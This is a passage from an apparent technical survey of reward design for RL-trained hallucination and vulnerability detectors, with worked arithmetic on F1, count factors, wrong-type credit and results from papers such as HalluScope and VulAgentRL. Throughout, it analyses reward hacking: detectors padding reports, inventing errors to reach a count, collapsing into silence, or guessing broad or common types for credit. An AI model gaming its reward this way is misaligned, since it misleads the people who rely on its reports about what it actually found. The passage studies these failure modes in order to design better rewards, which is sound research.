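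Matched overlap is for detectors that mark passages. The scorer pairs each reported span with at most one true span, choosing the pairing with the largest total overlap. It then adds up the intersection over union of the pairs and divides by the number of true errors. The 0.5 in the table assumes that the detector marked the faulty line exactly. If the intersection over union were 0.6, the score would be 0.3.

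Per-label credit gives an empty report 0.83 because ten of the twelve types are absent. If the list included all 956 CWE weaknesses, an empty report would score 0.998. This inflation doesn't change GRPO's advantages, which depend only on how many mistakes each report makes, with a miss counting as much as a false positive.

### One belief, several best reports

Suppose a detector reads a function and assigns probability 0.3 to the errors being {A, B}, 0.3 to {A, C}, and 0.4 to there being no error. The table gives the average reward for four possible reports when A, B and C are the only error types on the list. An empty report on a clean item has an F1 of 1. Any report on a clean item has a recall of 1, because there is nothing to miss.

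| Report | Exact match | Per-label credit | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **0.40** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| {A} | 0 | **0.67** | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| {A, B} | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 0.40 | **1.00** | **0.48** |

Exact match gives credit only if the whole set is right, so the detector should report the most probable set, which is the empty one. Under per-label credit, it should include A, which is 60% likely, and leave out B and C, which are each 30% likely. The report {A} contains 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1 mistake on average across the three labels, so its average score is 0.67.

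F1 gives the longest list, {A, B, C}, the highest average score. If either pair is real, this list contains both real errors and one false positive, so its F1 is 2 × 2/(2 + 3) = 0.8 and its average is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Reporting {A, B} scores 1 if that pair is real and 0.5 if the other one is, for an average of 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. Reporting {A} scores 0.67 in both cases, for an average of 0.40.

The best report under per-label credit and the best report under F1 are both certain to get the full set of errors wrong, because in this example A never occurs alone and the three errors never occur together.

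Waegeman, Dembczyński and colleagues (2013), in *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure Maximizers*, set out the general results behind this example. The best report for subset 0/1 loss is the most probable set. The best report for Hamming loss includes each label that is more likely present than absent. F1 has no such simple formula, but they give a procedure that finds the best report:

1. For each possible report length k, give every error type a score. The score is the sum of 2P/(s + k) over all the sets that contain the type, where P is the set's probability and s its size.
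2. Take the k types with the highest scores. Their total is the best average F1 that a report of length k can earn.
3. Compare these totals with the probability that there is no error, which is the average F1 of an empty report.

For k = 3 in the example, A scores 2 × 0.6/(2 + 3) = 0.24, and B and C score 0.12 each. The total is 0.48, as shown in the table.

Exact match and per-label credit lead to the same report if one set of error types has a probability above 0.5, because each type in that set is then more likely present than absent, and every other type is more likely absent. They also lead to the same report if the errors are independent given what the detector has read. The choice therefore matters most when the detector is unsure which errors are present and the errors are correlated.

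Waegeman and colleagues prove that a report chosen to minimise Hamming loss can fall short of the best average F1 by up to 0.5. For a report chosen for exact match, their formula gives a worst-case shortfall of 0.89 with 12 labels, which approaches 1 as the number of labels grows. In the example, both reports fall short by only 0.08.

They also show that separate probabilities for each error type aren't enough to find the best report under F1. For example, four types might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If every item has exactly one error, the best report is the first type alone. If half the items are clean and the other half have the first type and one of the others, the best report is empty, although the four probabilities are the same. Users of a detector that reports only a probability for each type couldn't tell these cases apart.

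Like the reporting threshold, these results assume that training maximises average reward, which GRPO does only approximately.

### Under F1, silence or a long list

In the example, let P be the probability that the function has any error, and keep {A, B} and {A, C} equally likely. The empty report earns 1 − P, {A} earns 0.67P, {A, B} earns 0.75P and {A, B, C} earns 0.8P. The detector should therefore report nothing if P is below 1/1.8 ≈ 0.56 and all three errors if P is above it, but never just one or two.

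F1 can therefore encourage both silence and padding, though silence has been easier to see in practice. Su and colleagues' hallucination detector, trained on span F1, drifted towards missing errors. *SOPO* (2026) uses the same reward for a detector that works over several turns, averaging the scores across turns so that correcting an error early earns a higher reward. Its 4-billion-parameter GRPO baseline has precision 7 to 28 points higher than recall in every set of span results on RAGTruth. One likely reason is that span boundaries are hard to place, which makes a long list worth less than the 0.8P in the example.

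### Stopping a detector from listing everything

Adding a finding never lowers a detector's recall. If the reward is based only on recall, a detector that chooses from a list of 12 error types gets full marks on every item by reporting all 12.

Object detection, where a model draws boxes around objects in an image, has a similar problem. *VLM-R1* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to models that read both images and text, and reports reward hacking in its object detection experiments. Om AI Lab, which built the system, lists reward changes that suppress redundant boxes among the project's main innovations.

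A designer can discourage over-reporting in three ways. The first is to subtract a penalty for each false positive, as in the graded reward for `load_table`. The second is to include precision, as F1 does. The third is to compare the number of findings with the number of real errors. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluScope*, do this by multiplying matched overlap by a count factor:

$$r_{\text{count}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(n-m)^2}{m}\right)$$

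The factor is 1 when the counts are equal and falls as the gap between them grows, whichever is larger. The next table applies each remedy to `load_table`, assuming every correct finding marks its line exactly. The last row shows a report that lists all 12 types.

| Report | Recall | Recall minus 0.25 per false positive | F1 | Matched overlap × count factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
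| One real, one spurious | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Both real | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both real, one spurious | 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Both real, ten spurious | 1 | 0 | 0.29 | about 0 |

If the detector finds one of the two errors, the matched overlap is 0.5 and the count factor is exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.61, so the reward is 0.30. If it finds both but also reports one spurious error, the overlap is 1 and the count factor is again 0.61, so the reward is 0.61.

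The count factor is the most effective at deterring very long lists, but it can reward a detector for inventing errors to reach the right count. A detector that has found one of two errors earns 0.30 by reporting it alone and 0.50 by adding an invented one. The incentive grows with the number of errors. If an item has five errors and the detector has found three, reporting only those three earns 0.6 × exp(−4/5) ≈ 0.27, and adding two random guesses raises the score to 0.6. F1 and the false-positive penalty both lower the score for such guesses.

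A fixed penalty for false positives makes the detector more cautious on items with many errors, where a reviewer might well prefer the opposite. If each of an item's m errors adds 1/m to the score and a false positive subtracts 0.25, reporting a finding raises the expected score only when its probability of being correct exceeds 0.25/(0.25 + 1/m). That threshold is 20% for an item with one error, 33% for two and 56% for five. If the score also has a floor of zero, as in the `load_table` reward, further false positives no longer lower the score once it reaches zero. Without the floor, ten false positives would lower a score of 1 to −1.5.

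### Matching marked passages

A scorer needs a rule for when a marked passage counts as finding an error. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) consider it too strict to require exact boundaries, because their human annotators often disagreed about where an unsupported passage began and ended. When an expert who had not produced the reference labels marked the test texts, their span F1 on news summaries was only 0.40, even with partial credit.

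Their measure defines recall as the average share of each true span that the reported spans cover, and precision as the average share of each reported span that the true spans cover. Every error therefore has equal weight, whatever its length. Counting characters over the whole text, as Su and colleagues do, gives long errors more weight. If a text has a wrong figure of 6 characters and an invented sentence of 94, a detector that marks only the sentence has a recall of 0.94 by characters and 0.5 by spans.

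Coverage and one-to-one matching differ in how they treat merged and split findings. Suppose the errors are words 11 to 20 and words 31 to 40, and the detector marks words 11 to 40 as one span. Coverage gives this span a recall of 1, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.8. Under one-to-one matching, the span can match only one error, with an intersection over union of 10/30. Dividing by the number of errors, two, gives 0.17, and the count factor lowers this to 0.10.

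The reverse mistake, reporting one ten-word error as two adjacent halves, earns full credit for coverage but only 0.5 × exp(−1) ≈ 0.18 under matching with the count factor. Whether that is fair depends on how consistently the labels divide errors into spans. Jin and colleagues reduce the problem by instructing their labeling model to merge adjacent spans of the same type.

### How HalluScope combines location, count and type

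HalluScope is a pair of models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, that check answers to questions about images. They mark each hallucinated passage and assign it one of 12 types, such as a wrong object, a wrong colour or a calculation error. The full reward is

$$R = \mathbb{I}_{\text{format}}\left[(1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{content}}\, r_{\text{count}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{cls}}\right]$$

The first factor is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The content term, r_content, is matched overlap. The type term, r_cls, is the same sum of overlaps, again divided by m, but only over matched pairs whose types agree, so a correct type name on the wrong passage earns nothing. Jin and colleagues set λ to 0.3. A report with only the null check, marked exactly and named correctly, would earn 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.36. A report with both errors and a spurious one would earn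 0.7 × 0.61 + 0.3 = 0.72.

The type term has no count factor, so on its own it behaves like recall and doesn't discourage long lists. In the example with A, B and C, both possible error sets have two members, so the detector should name A and guess between B and C. The detection part of the reward favours such a report. If a correct empty report earns 1, {A, B} averages 0.45, an empty report 0.40 and {A, B, C} 0.36. With correct types, {A, B} still scores higher than {A, B, C} when λ is 0.3, by 0.45 to 0.43, but when λ is 0.5, {A, B, C} scores highest, at 0.48.

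The formulas are undefined for a response without errors, because the overlap and the exponent both require division by zero, and the paper gives no rule for this case. The gap is easy to miss because the training data are built to contain errors. Google's Gemini-3-Pro inserted hallucinations into the base model's answer if it was correct, and marked the existing hallucinations if it was wrong. The 27,666 training items have an average of 5.1 marked spans each.

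If every training item is flawed, the detector is never rewarded for leaving a correct response unmarked, although its instructions require this. Anyone who uses this reward on ordinary data would have to add error-free items and a rule for scoring them, such as the score of 1 that *SOPO* gives for a correct empty report. Under such a rule, a single false positive on an error-free item would lower the score sharply, whereas on a flawed item it removes only part of the score.

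### Results and ablations

Jin and colleagues trained the models first on the labelled examples and then with GRPO for 250 steps. They tested detection on MHALO, a public set of 2,000 responses with marked hallucinations, using a lenient F1 that gives partial credit for overlap and a strict one that requires an overlap of at least 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.0 on the lenient measure and 57.6 on the strict one, up from 36.9 and 30.4 before this training. Gemini-3-Flash, the best of the general-purpose models they tested, scored 59.3 and 48.6.

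They tested how well models name the type of error on 733 items of their own. HalluScope's F1, averaged equally over the 12 types, was 51.7, compared with 49.1 for Gemini-3-Pro. HalluScope was weak on calculation errors, with an F1 of 15.8 compared with 63.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

These comparisons don't show how much the reward contributed, since there are no results for the model after supervised training alone. The test items for types also came from the same pipeline as the training items, so HalluScope had already trained on that pipeline's labelling patterns. Three people checked the labels of 100 of these items, and a majority judged the labels correct for 86.

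The ablations, which each remove or change one part of the reward, are more informative about the design. Dashes mark combinations that Jin and colleagues do not report.

| Reward | MHALO, lenient F1 | MHALO, strict F1 | Types, equal weight per type | Types, all spans pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.3 (standard) | 64.0 | 57.6 | 51.7 | 59.6 |
| Detection term only | 61.3 | 55.3 | – | – |
| Type term only | – | – | 38.2 | 40.5 |
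| λ = 0.1 | 62.0 | 56.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| λ = 0.5 | 62.9 | 57.0 | 52.5 | 59.6 |
| λ = 0.7 | 64.9 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 58.9 |
| Overlap and count averaged | 62.7 | 57.4 | 52.0 | 59.5 |

Removing the detection term has by far the largest effect, lowering the type scores by 13 and 19 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that a detector has to locate errors accurately before it can name them. The count factor suggests another explanation. Without the detection term, nothing in the reward discourages extra findings, and false positives lower both type scores. With λ at 0.7, the detection term has a weight of only 0.3, yet the type scores are almost as high as in the standard version, so a small deterrent to over-reporting may be enough. Precision and recall would settle the question, but the paper gives only F1.

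Most of the other differences are a few points or less, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The lenient score on MHALO goes up, down and up again as λ rises, which looks more like noise than a trend. The evidence is weak both for choosing λ = 0.3 over the other values and for multiplying overlap by the count factor instead of averaging the two.

In theory, averaging should be worse than multiplying, because a report with the right number of findings, all in the wrong places, earns 0.5 instead of 0. Since the training items have about five errors each, a detector could earn much of that 0.5 by always marking five passages. The scores show no sign of this, perhaps because supervised training had already taught the model to find real errors, which earn more.

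### Finer credit needs finer labels

The HalluScope experiments compare versions of one graded reward, while *HARPO* (2026) compares a hallucination detector trained with span supervision to one trained only on a binary reward for its verdict on the whole response. Span supervision mainly improved span detection, raising overall span F1 from 44.4 to 50.4 but verdict F1 only from 77.4 to 78.1. On question answering, however, a model with only supervised fine-tuning had a span F1 of 61.3, compared with 53.6 for the detector with span supervision.

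Span rewards also depend on reliable span labels. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector on answers that another model writes to contain hallucinations. That model is typically small and struggles to mark correctly what it has made up, so the paper uses a binary reward for the detector's verdict instead of span F1. A designer with noisy span labels faces the same choice, because a graded reward based on wrong spans would penalise a detector for marking the right ones.

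### Errors that exist only in combination

In `load_table`, each error does harm by itself, so finding one is useful even if the detector misses the other. In symlink following, by contrast, the three parts (a predictable file name, loose permissions and a race condition) may each be harmless alone. If the labels list the three parts separately, a detector that reports only the loose permissions has a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.5. It can get that score by flagging loose permissions wherever they appear, without recognizing that an attack is possible. A reviewer may dismiss such a report, since loose permissions are fine in most programs.

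Exact match fits these errors better because their parts are errors only in combination. As *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) explains, this loss encourages a model to get combinations right even if its predictions for individual labels become worse. The designer can apply exact match to each error instead of the whole item. If the labels treat the three parts of the symlink attack as one error and the missing null check as another, a detector can still get half credit for finding one of the two errors, but no credit for finding only one of the attack's three parts.

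A reward can also fall between proportional credit and exact match. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) introduces a family of losses meant to overcome the disadvantages of both Hamming loss and subset 0/1 loss. A simple reward with a similar effect raises the share of parts found to a power. With an exponent of 2, finding one part of three gives 0.11, two gives 0.44 and all three gives 1. An exponent of 1 gives proportional credit, and a very large one is close to exact match. Small credits let a detector learn before it can find the whole error, though it might then learn to find only the easiest part.

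The credit a part deserves also depends on how programmers use the report. The symlink attack fails if any of its three conditions is missing, so a programmer who tightens the permissions stops it even if the detector didn't identify why they mattered. If programmers act on every finding, finding one condition may deserve nearly as much credit as finding all three. If they first have to be convinced that something is wrong, the detector has to report how the conditions work together.

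## Credit for a real error given the wrong type

A detector that flags line 2 of `load_table` as a buffer overflow has found a real error but given it the wrong type. If the wrong-type credit w is too low, a detector that often gets the type wrong can earn more reward by not reporting errors. If w is too high, the detector gains little reward by getting the type right.

### One detector, four rewards

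The best evidence on strict rewards comes from Li and colleagues, who trained the same vulnerability detector with four different rewards. They first trained Qwen3-4B with supervised learning on analyses by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, keeping only those that a judge model accepted as correct. They then trained it further with GRPO. The training set has 15,594 functions from pairs of flawed and patched versions, so about half are flawed.

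| Reward | What earns credit on a flawed function | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The verdict "vulnerable" | +1 or −1 |
| Type | The labelled CWE type, or its direct parent or child | +1 or −1 |
| Root cause | An explanation that matches the known flaw, according to a judge model | +1 or −1 |
| Specification | The right type, plus the right location and reasoning | −0.4, or 0.4 to 1 |

For the specification reward, a language model writes a checklist for each function in advance, using the patch and the public description of the flaw. An answer with the wrong type scores −0.4, while one with the right type scores at least 0.4, which the location and explanation can raise to 1. *VULPO* (2025) similarly bases its reward on a correct prediction, an accurate location and a relevant analysis.

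Two of the four rewards made the detector worse. With the type reward, it came to call nearly everything safe, and with the label reward, it ended up performing worse than the supervised model it had started from. The root-cause reward clearly improved the detector. The specification reward made learning even more efficient, but it required writing many checklists.

Li and colleagues say the label reward fails because it rewards guesses. A detector gets +1 for calling a flawed function vulnerable even when its reason is wrong, so training reinforces the faulty reasoning along with the verdict. Their test counts a detection only if the root cause is right, so these answers get no credit there.

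They also trained Qwen3-4B with the method from *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Simoni, Fontana and colleagues, 2025). The method rewards format, correctness and reasoning, and changes their weights during training to prevent reward hacking. According to Li and colleagues, the reward still depends mainly on the label. The resulting model got 12.04% of pairs right, compared with 14.95% after supervised training alone.

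They say the type reward can also be hacked, because a detector can guess a common type, such as buffer overflow, without understanding the code. But a detector that relied on such guesses would flag many functions, and this one came to flag few.

### Why a strict type reward can favour silence

The reporting threshold offers an explanation. Rewards of +1 and −1 lead to the same decisions as 1 and 0, so if every flag on a clean function counts as wrong, the general formula applies with w = 0, c = 0 and k = 1. For a detector that names the right type with probability q, flagging pays only if

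$$p > \frac{1}{1+q}$$

Li and colleagues checked 400 answers from the original Qwen3-4B and found that 16 of its 138 correct detections (about 12%) named an acceptable type. With q = 0.12, the threshold is 1/1.12 ≈ 0.89. Since half the functions are flawed, a flag is worth raising only if the evidence in the code favors a flaw by more than 8 to 1. A detector that rarely has such strong evidence does best by calling nearly every function safe.

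This arithmetic is only illustrative. The 12% figure is from before the model's supervised training, which may have made it better at identifying error types, and q will vary between functions. But even at q = 0.3, the threshold would be 0.77.

GRPO adds to the pressure towards silence. Suppose the detector flags half of all functions, whether or not they are flawed. Only 6% of its answers to a flawed function then earn +1, and a group of eight answers has a 61% chance of containing no +1. The detector learns nothing from such a group. On a clean function, half the answers earn +1, so almost every group pushes the detector towards silence.

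The explanation depends on a detail of the scoring that the paper leaves open. In their tests, Li and colleagues accept reports of other flaws in patched code, but they don't state whether the type reward does the same. If it does, a false alarm costs the detector only when it names the old type. Let s be the probability of that. Flagging then pays when

$$p > \frac{s}{s+q}$$

If a detector names the old type equally often before and after the patch, then s = q and the threshold is only 0.5, so the threshold wouldn't explain the collapse.

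The root-cause reward definitely uses the lenient rule, since its judge accepts reports of other flaws in patched code. That could be why it avoided the collapse even though it gives no credit for a wrong root cause and the original model identified the root cause about as rarely as the type. So the strictness on flawed functions may have been harmless by itself, and the collapse may have come from combining it with full reward for reporting nothing on clean functions. Training with the type reward under each rule for patched code would settle this.

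Li and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, a common addition to GRPO that lowers the objective as the model drifts from a frozen reference model. Leaving it out made a collapse easier, but that can't explain why the type reward collapsed and the root-cause reward didn't, because neither run had the penalty.

### What careful typing earns

At the lenient end, the detector reports errors readily but may stop caring what it calls them. When it flags a real error, its average reward is

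$$q + (1-q)w = w + (1-w)q$$

If a detector raises its type accuracy from q₀ to q₁ by working carefully, its average reward for each real error rises by (1 − w)(q₁ − q₀). Suppose a careless detector always names the most common type and is right 30% of the time, while a careful one is right 70% of the time. Choosing types carefully then adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the average reward when w = 0.2, but only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 when w = 0.8.

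The next table shows this gain and the reporting threshold for a detector with 12% type accuracy, again with c = 0 and k = 1.

| Wrong-type credit w | Threshold for flagging | Gain from careful typing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

A designer who wants a detector to name types accurately and flag errors readily can get both by lowering c + k, which changes the threshold but not the gain. With w = 0 and q = 0.12, setting c + k to 0.12 lowers the threshold to 0.5. GRPO's division cancels a change in k on clean items, so the designer would have to scale down the advantages on those items instead, as Su and colleagues did for their hallucination detector. The scaling would also need to change during training. If the detector learned to name 70% of types correctly, its threshold would fall to 0.12/0.82 ≈ 0.15,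 and it would flag far too much.

A gain of 0.08 is small, but it is still a gain, so a lenient reward doesn't produce sloppy classification unless careful typing also costs something. It could cost detections. A detector with a limited answer length might spend its words on telling an integer overflow from a buffer overflow and never get to the end of a long function. Suppose the careless detector finds 70% of errors and the careful one finds 60%. Their average rewards per error are:

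| Detector | Errors found | Type accuracy | Reward at w = 0.2 | Reward at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 70% | 30% | 0.31 | **0.60** |
| Careful | 60% | 70% | **0.46** | 0.56 |

The careless detector earns the higher reward once w exceeds about 0.68. Whether that is bad depends on the user, who may well prefer finding ten more of every hundred errors to getting more accurate error types.

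Under GRPO, the effect of w also depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose a function has one error, and of four answers, one names the right type, two name a wrong type and one misses the error. With w = 0.2, the advantages are +1.69 for the right type, −0.39 for each wrong type and −0.91 for the miss. With w = 0.8, they are +0.91, +0.39 and −1.69. Training therefore makes the wrong-type answers less likely when w = 0.2 and more likely when w = 0.8.

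In general, an answer that finds the error but gives the wrong type gains probability whenever w is above the group's average reward. Early in training, when most answers miss the error, even a small w reinforces such answers, which is useful because the detector has to find errors before it can name them. If every answer in a group finds the error and only the types differ, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages the same for every w below 1. For example, if two answers give the right type and two give the wrong one, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1 whether w is 0.2 or 0.8. Sloppy classification is therefore most likely on errors that the detector still often misses, or in versions of GRPO that leave out the division.

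### Credit by distance in a hierarchy

A single value of w treats all wrong types alike, even though calling an out-of-bounds write an out-of-bounds read is a smaller mistake than calling it a weak password. A hierarchy such as CWE provides a way to measure the difference.

Adnan, Srun and Kuhn (2026), in *From Evaluation to Optimisation*, train a model to name the CWE type of a flaw in a Python function. They use a penalty P from ALPHA, their earlier benchmark, which is small for a type near the true one in the hierarchy and large for an unrelated type. An answer that is too general costs more than one that is too specific, because it loses information that someone would need to repair the code. The reward is

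$$R = 1 - \frac{P}{P_{\max}}$$

so the exact type earns 1 and the worst possible type earns 0. The formula needs a true type to measure the distance from, and has no term for a clean function. A detector that also had to clear functions would need a separate rule for them.

Adnan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and tested it on 342 functions from a different dataset, SVEN, which covers four types. The table gives the total penalty, so lower is better.

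| Training | Total penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 753.2 | – |
| GRPO, default settings, 121 functions | 690.6 | −8.3% |
| GRPO, best settings, 499 functions | 543.1 | −27.9% |
| GRPO from a supervised model, 121 functions | 1450.5 | +92.6% |
| GRPO on unfiltered data from another source | 1763.0 | +134.1% |
| Best supervised classifier | 2123.5 | +181.9% |

The 8.3% is the safer estimate. Adnan and colleagues chose the best settings, including when to stop training, by their scores on SVEN itself. Each result also comes from a single training run. The stopping point mattered a lot, because one more pass through the data raised the best run's penalty from 543.1 to 642.1.

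They also have no GRPO run with a plain right-or-wrong reward. They point out that graded credit can teach the model something even when every answer in a group is wrong, as long as some are closer than others. That is a good argument for graded credit, but they acknowledge that the improvement might have come from reinforcement learning with any sensible reward. The experiment therefore shows that a hierarchy penalty can work as a reward, but not that the hierarchy helps.

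### VulAgentRL: type credit as a small bonus

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Is the Verifier*, add the type credit one piece at a time, which gives a better view of its effect. Their detector, VulAgentRL, is a 7-billion-parameter model that investigates a function by querying a code property graph, a map of the program's syntax, control flow and data flow. It can look up which functions call the one under review, for example, or where a value comes from. It then reports a verdict, a CWE type and the parts of the graph that support its conclusion. The reward is

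$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{type}}$$

The verdict term is 1 or 0. The evidence term is the F1 overlap between the graph nodes that the detector cites and those that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, cited for the same function. The type term is 1 for the exact type, 0.5 for a direct parent or child of that type, and 0 for anything else. The detector receives credit for type only if it correctly flags a flawed function.

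Leaving the evidence aside, the right verdict earns 0.6 with an unrelated type, 0.7 with a closely related type and 0.8 with the exact type. This is lenient, since an unrelated type still earns 75% of the full 0.8 and a closely related one earns 87.5%. Training uses a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the small weight on the type stays small.

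The ablation starts from the untrained model and adds one component per row. In the third column, a pair is correct if the detector flags the flawed version and clears the patched one, regardless of the error type or reason it gives.

| Version | Added | Pairs right | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | 6.6% | 52.3% | 37.7 |
| A1 | Supervised training | 26.4% | 54.5% | 53.1 |
| A2 | GRPO, verdict reward only | 27.7% | 56.7% | 57.7 |
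| A3 | Type credit | 28.9% | 58.6% | 54.5 |
| A4 | Evidence credit | 37.8% | 63.3% | 60.3 |

Type credit raised the share of pairs by 1.2 points, which is only one or two pairs if the test split holds about a tenth of the 1,122 functions. F1 fell. On balanced pairs, the accuracy and F1 figures imply that recall fell from about 59% to 50% and the false-alarm rate from about 46% to 32%, so the detector flagged less often. The threshold formula predicts slightly more flagging, because only a flag can earn the type bonus. The difference could be noise, or the detector may have learned to flag only errors whose type it could name.

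None of these measures takes the error type into account, so the experiment can't show whether type credit achieved its most obvious purpose, making the detector better at naming types. Evidence credit added 8.9 points, a much larger effect, but Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test it without type credit.

Unlike the label reward in the four-reward comparison, the verdict-only version, A2, improved slightly on its supervised start and erred towards flagging. It called both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% for the full system. The improvement is consistent with the earlier failure, since this test ignores the detector's reasons. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the over-flagging to the detector exploiting how common each verdict is, but in balanced pairs the two verdicts are equally common. A detector that can't tell the two versions apart earns the same average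 reward for flagging both as for clearing both, so a verdict-only reward does nothing to stop it drifting towards either verdict.

The full system did better than Claude Opus 4.7, which got 27.3% of pairs right, but Opus saw only the function and couldn't query the graph. On 648 functions from projects outside the main dataset, VulAgentRL got 30.2% right, compared with 24.8% after supervised training alone. It handles rare errors poorly. With 16 clean functions for every flawed one, it found 67% of the flaws, but only 11% of its flags were correct. This usually happens when a model is trained on balanced pairs and tested on data where most code is fine.

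### When the broad category is the best answer

Partial credit for related error types creates a new shortcut. Suppose a detector assigns 100% probability to a function breaking the bounds of a memory buffer, with 45% on an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), 35% on an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) and 20% on other direct children of CWE-119, the general category for such errors. The table shows the average type credit for two possible answers.

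| Answer | Exact match only | VulAgentRL's rule | Full credit for parent or child |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-787, the likeliest type | **0.45** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| CWE-119, the parent | 0 | **0.50** | **1.00** |

Under VulAgentRL's rule, the detector earns more by naming the parent whenever no single child is more than 50% likely. The incentive is weak, because the type term has a weight of 0.2 and the difference here is 0.01 of the total reward. The last column shows the type reward rule from Li and colleagues. A detector trained on that rule should name a specific type only when it is certain.

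A second gap in their rule is that it accepts a report if any listed type matches, so listing more types can only help when the function is flawed. Naming parent types and listing several types would both have raised q and lowered the threshold for flagging. The detector that stopped flagging errors evidently hadn't learned to do either by then.

Giving less credit for the parent reduces the problem. If the parent receives credit v and the detector is sure of the family, naming the parent is better only when v is higher than the probability of the most likely child. With v = 0.3, the detector in the example should name CWE-787. The ALPHA penalty has a similar effect because it penalizes overly general answers more heavily. When an item's label is itself a parent, the detector should lose little credit for naming a child of that label, since the child may be a correct description that the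 labeler didn't bother to look up.

A detector that can't identify the type can also default to the most common one. In SVEN, SQL injection (CWE-89) accounts for 54% of the functions, so a model that always answered CWE-89 would be exactly right more than half the time. Adnan and colleagues don't compare their models with this strategy. They credit the KL penalty with preventing it, but they didn't train a model without the penalty, and lowering its weight from 0.04 to 0.02 improved the scores after two passes through the data.

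They also blame the KL penalty for the poor result of GRPO when it started from a supervised model. They say the supervised model was already biased towards SQL injection and the KL penalty preserved that bias. But SQL injection is usually the right answer in the test set, so it is hard to see why the bias would nearly double the total penalty there.

### Asking about the type separately

Another solution is to ask for the type separately, so that a wrong type can't cancel the credit for finding the error. HalluScope does this partly, by adding a type term to its detection reward. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses supervised training, which needs no wrong-type credit.

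Their model, PathFinder-PRM, is a process reward model, which scores each step of a mathematical solution. For each step it runs twice:

1. In the first run it answers two yes-or-no questions. One is whether the step has a mathematical error, such as a wrong calculation. The other is whether it has a consistency error, such as a contradiction with an earlier step.
2. In the second run it reads those two answers and estimates whether the step is correct and useful. This estimate is the step's score.

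The model answers both type questions in parallel so that one answer doesn't influence the other. It has to answer them for every step, so it can't skip a hard question, whereas a detector trained with a strict type reward can do so by reporting no error.

Pala and colleagues trained two simpler versions for comparison. In its first run, one predicts only whether there is any error. The other skips the first run and predicts the score directly. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, and PRMBench tests for subtler faults. In the search test, the model's scores guide another model as it solves problems.

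| Version | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then the score | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3 |
| Any error, then the score | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4 |
| Score only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5 |

Separating the error types helped on all three tests, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The 2.9-point gain in search is an average over six sets of problems, and it comes entirely from the two smallest, AIME (30 problems) and AMC (40 problems). The version with error types solved six more problems there. On the other four sets, the two versions have the same average, 51.7. When Pala and colleagues trained on human-labelled solutions alone, the full method beat the score-only version by 0.3 points on ProcessBench.

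The types here are also much easier than CWE's. There are only two, a step can have both, and another language model supplied the labels for the wrong steps. Other detectors can still use the same arrangement, in which the detector first decides whether an error exists and earns its full detection reward for that. A separate type reward can then be as strict as the designer likes without increasing the incentive to report no error.

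### When a wrong type is expensive

The right value of w depends on what happens after the detector reports an error. Suppose a correct report with the right type saves a maintainer 60 minutes and a false alarm wastes 5, so c = 5/60 ≈ 0.08 and k = 0. If a programmer reads the report, looks at the flagged line and works out the problem from there, a wrong type might still save 45 minutes, and w is 0.75. If the type instead selects an automatic repair, a wrong type produces a useless patch that takes 5 minutes to reject. It then does as much harm as a false alarm, and w is −0.08. The threshold for flagging is:

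| Use of the report | w | Type accuracy 40% | Type accuracy 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer reads it | 0.75 | 9% | 10% |
| It selects an automatic repair | −0.08 | 19% | 64% |

Type accuracy hardly matters to the programmer, so the detector should report almost anything plausible. In automatic repair, a detector that names only 12% of types correctly should flag an error only when it has strong evidence, because most of its flags would lead to bad patches. Strict scoring of the type is also reasonable when the type decides which team receives the report, or when a company uses the counts of each type to decide what to fix first.

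A designer could also let the detector report an error without naming its type. If such a report earns 0.5 when the error is real and a wrong type earns nothing, the detector should name a type only when it is more than 50% sure of it. With c = 0 and k = 1, this option lowers the reporting threshold from 89% to 67% for a detector with 12% type accuracy. A detector with 70% type accuracy still earns more by naming the type. None of the experiments above rewards untyped reports.

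## Sudden jumps in the reward

A reward jump, or cliff, is a large change in reward caused by a small change in the answer. Every binary correctness reward has one, at the boundary between fully correct answers and all others. Graded rewards often have jumps too, because designers build these rewards from cut-offs, gates and products.

### Where jumps come from

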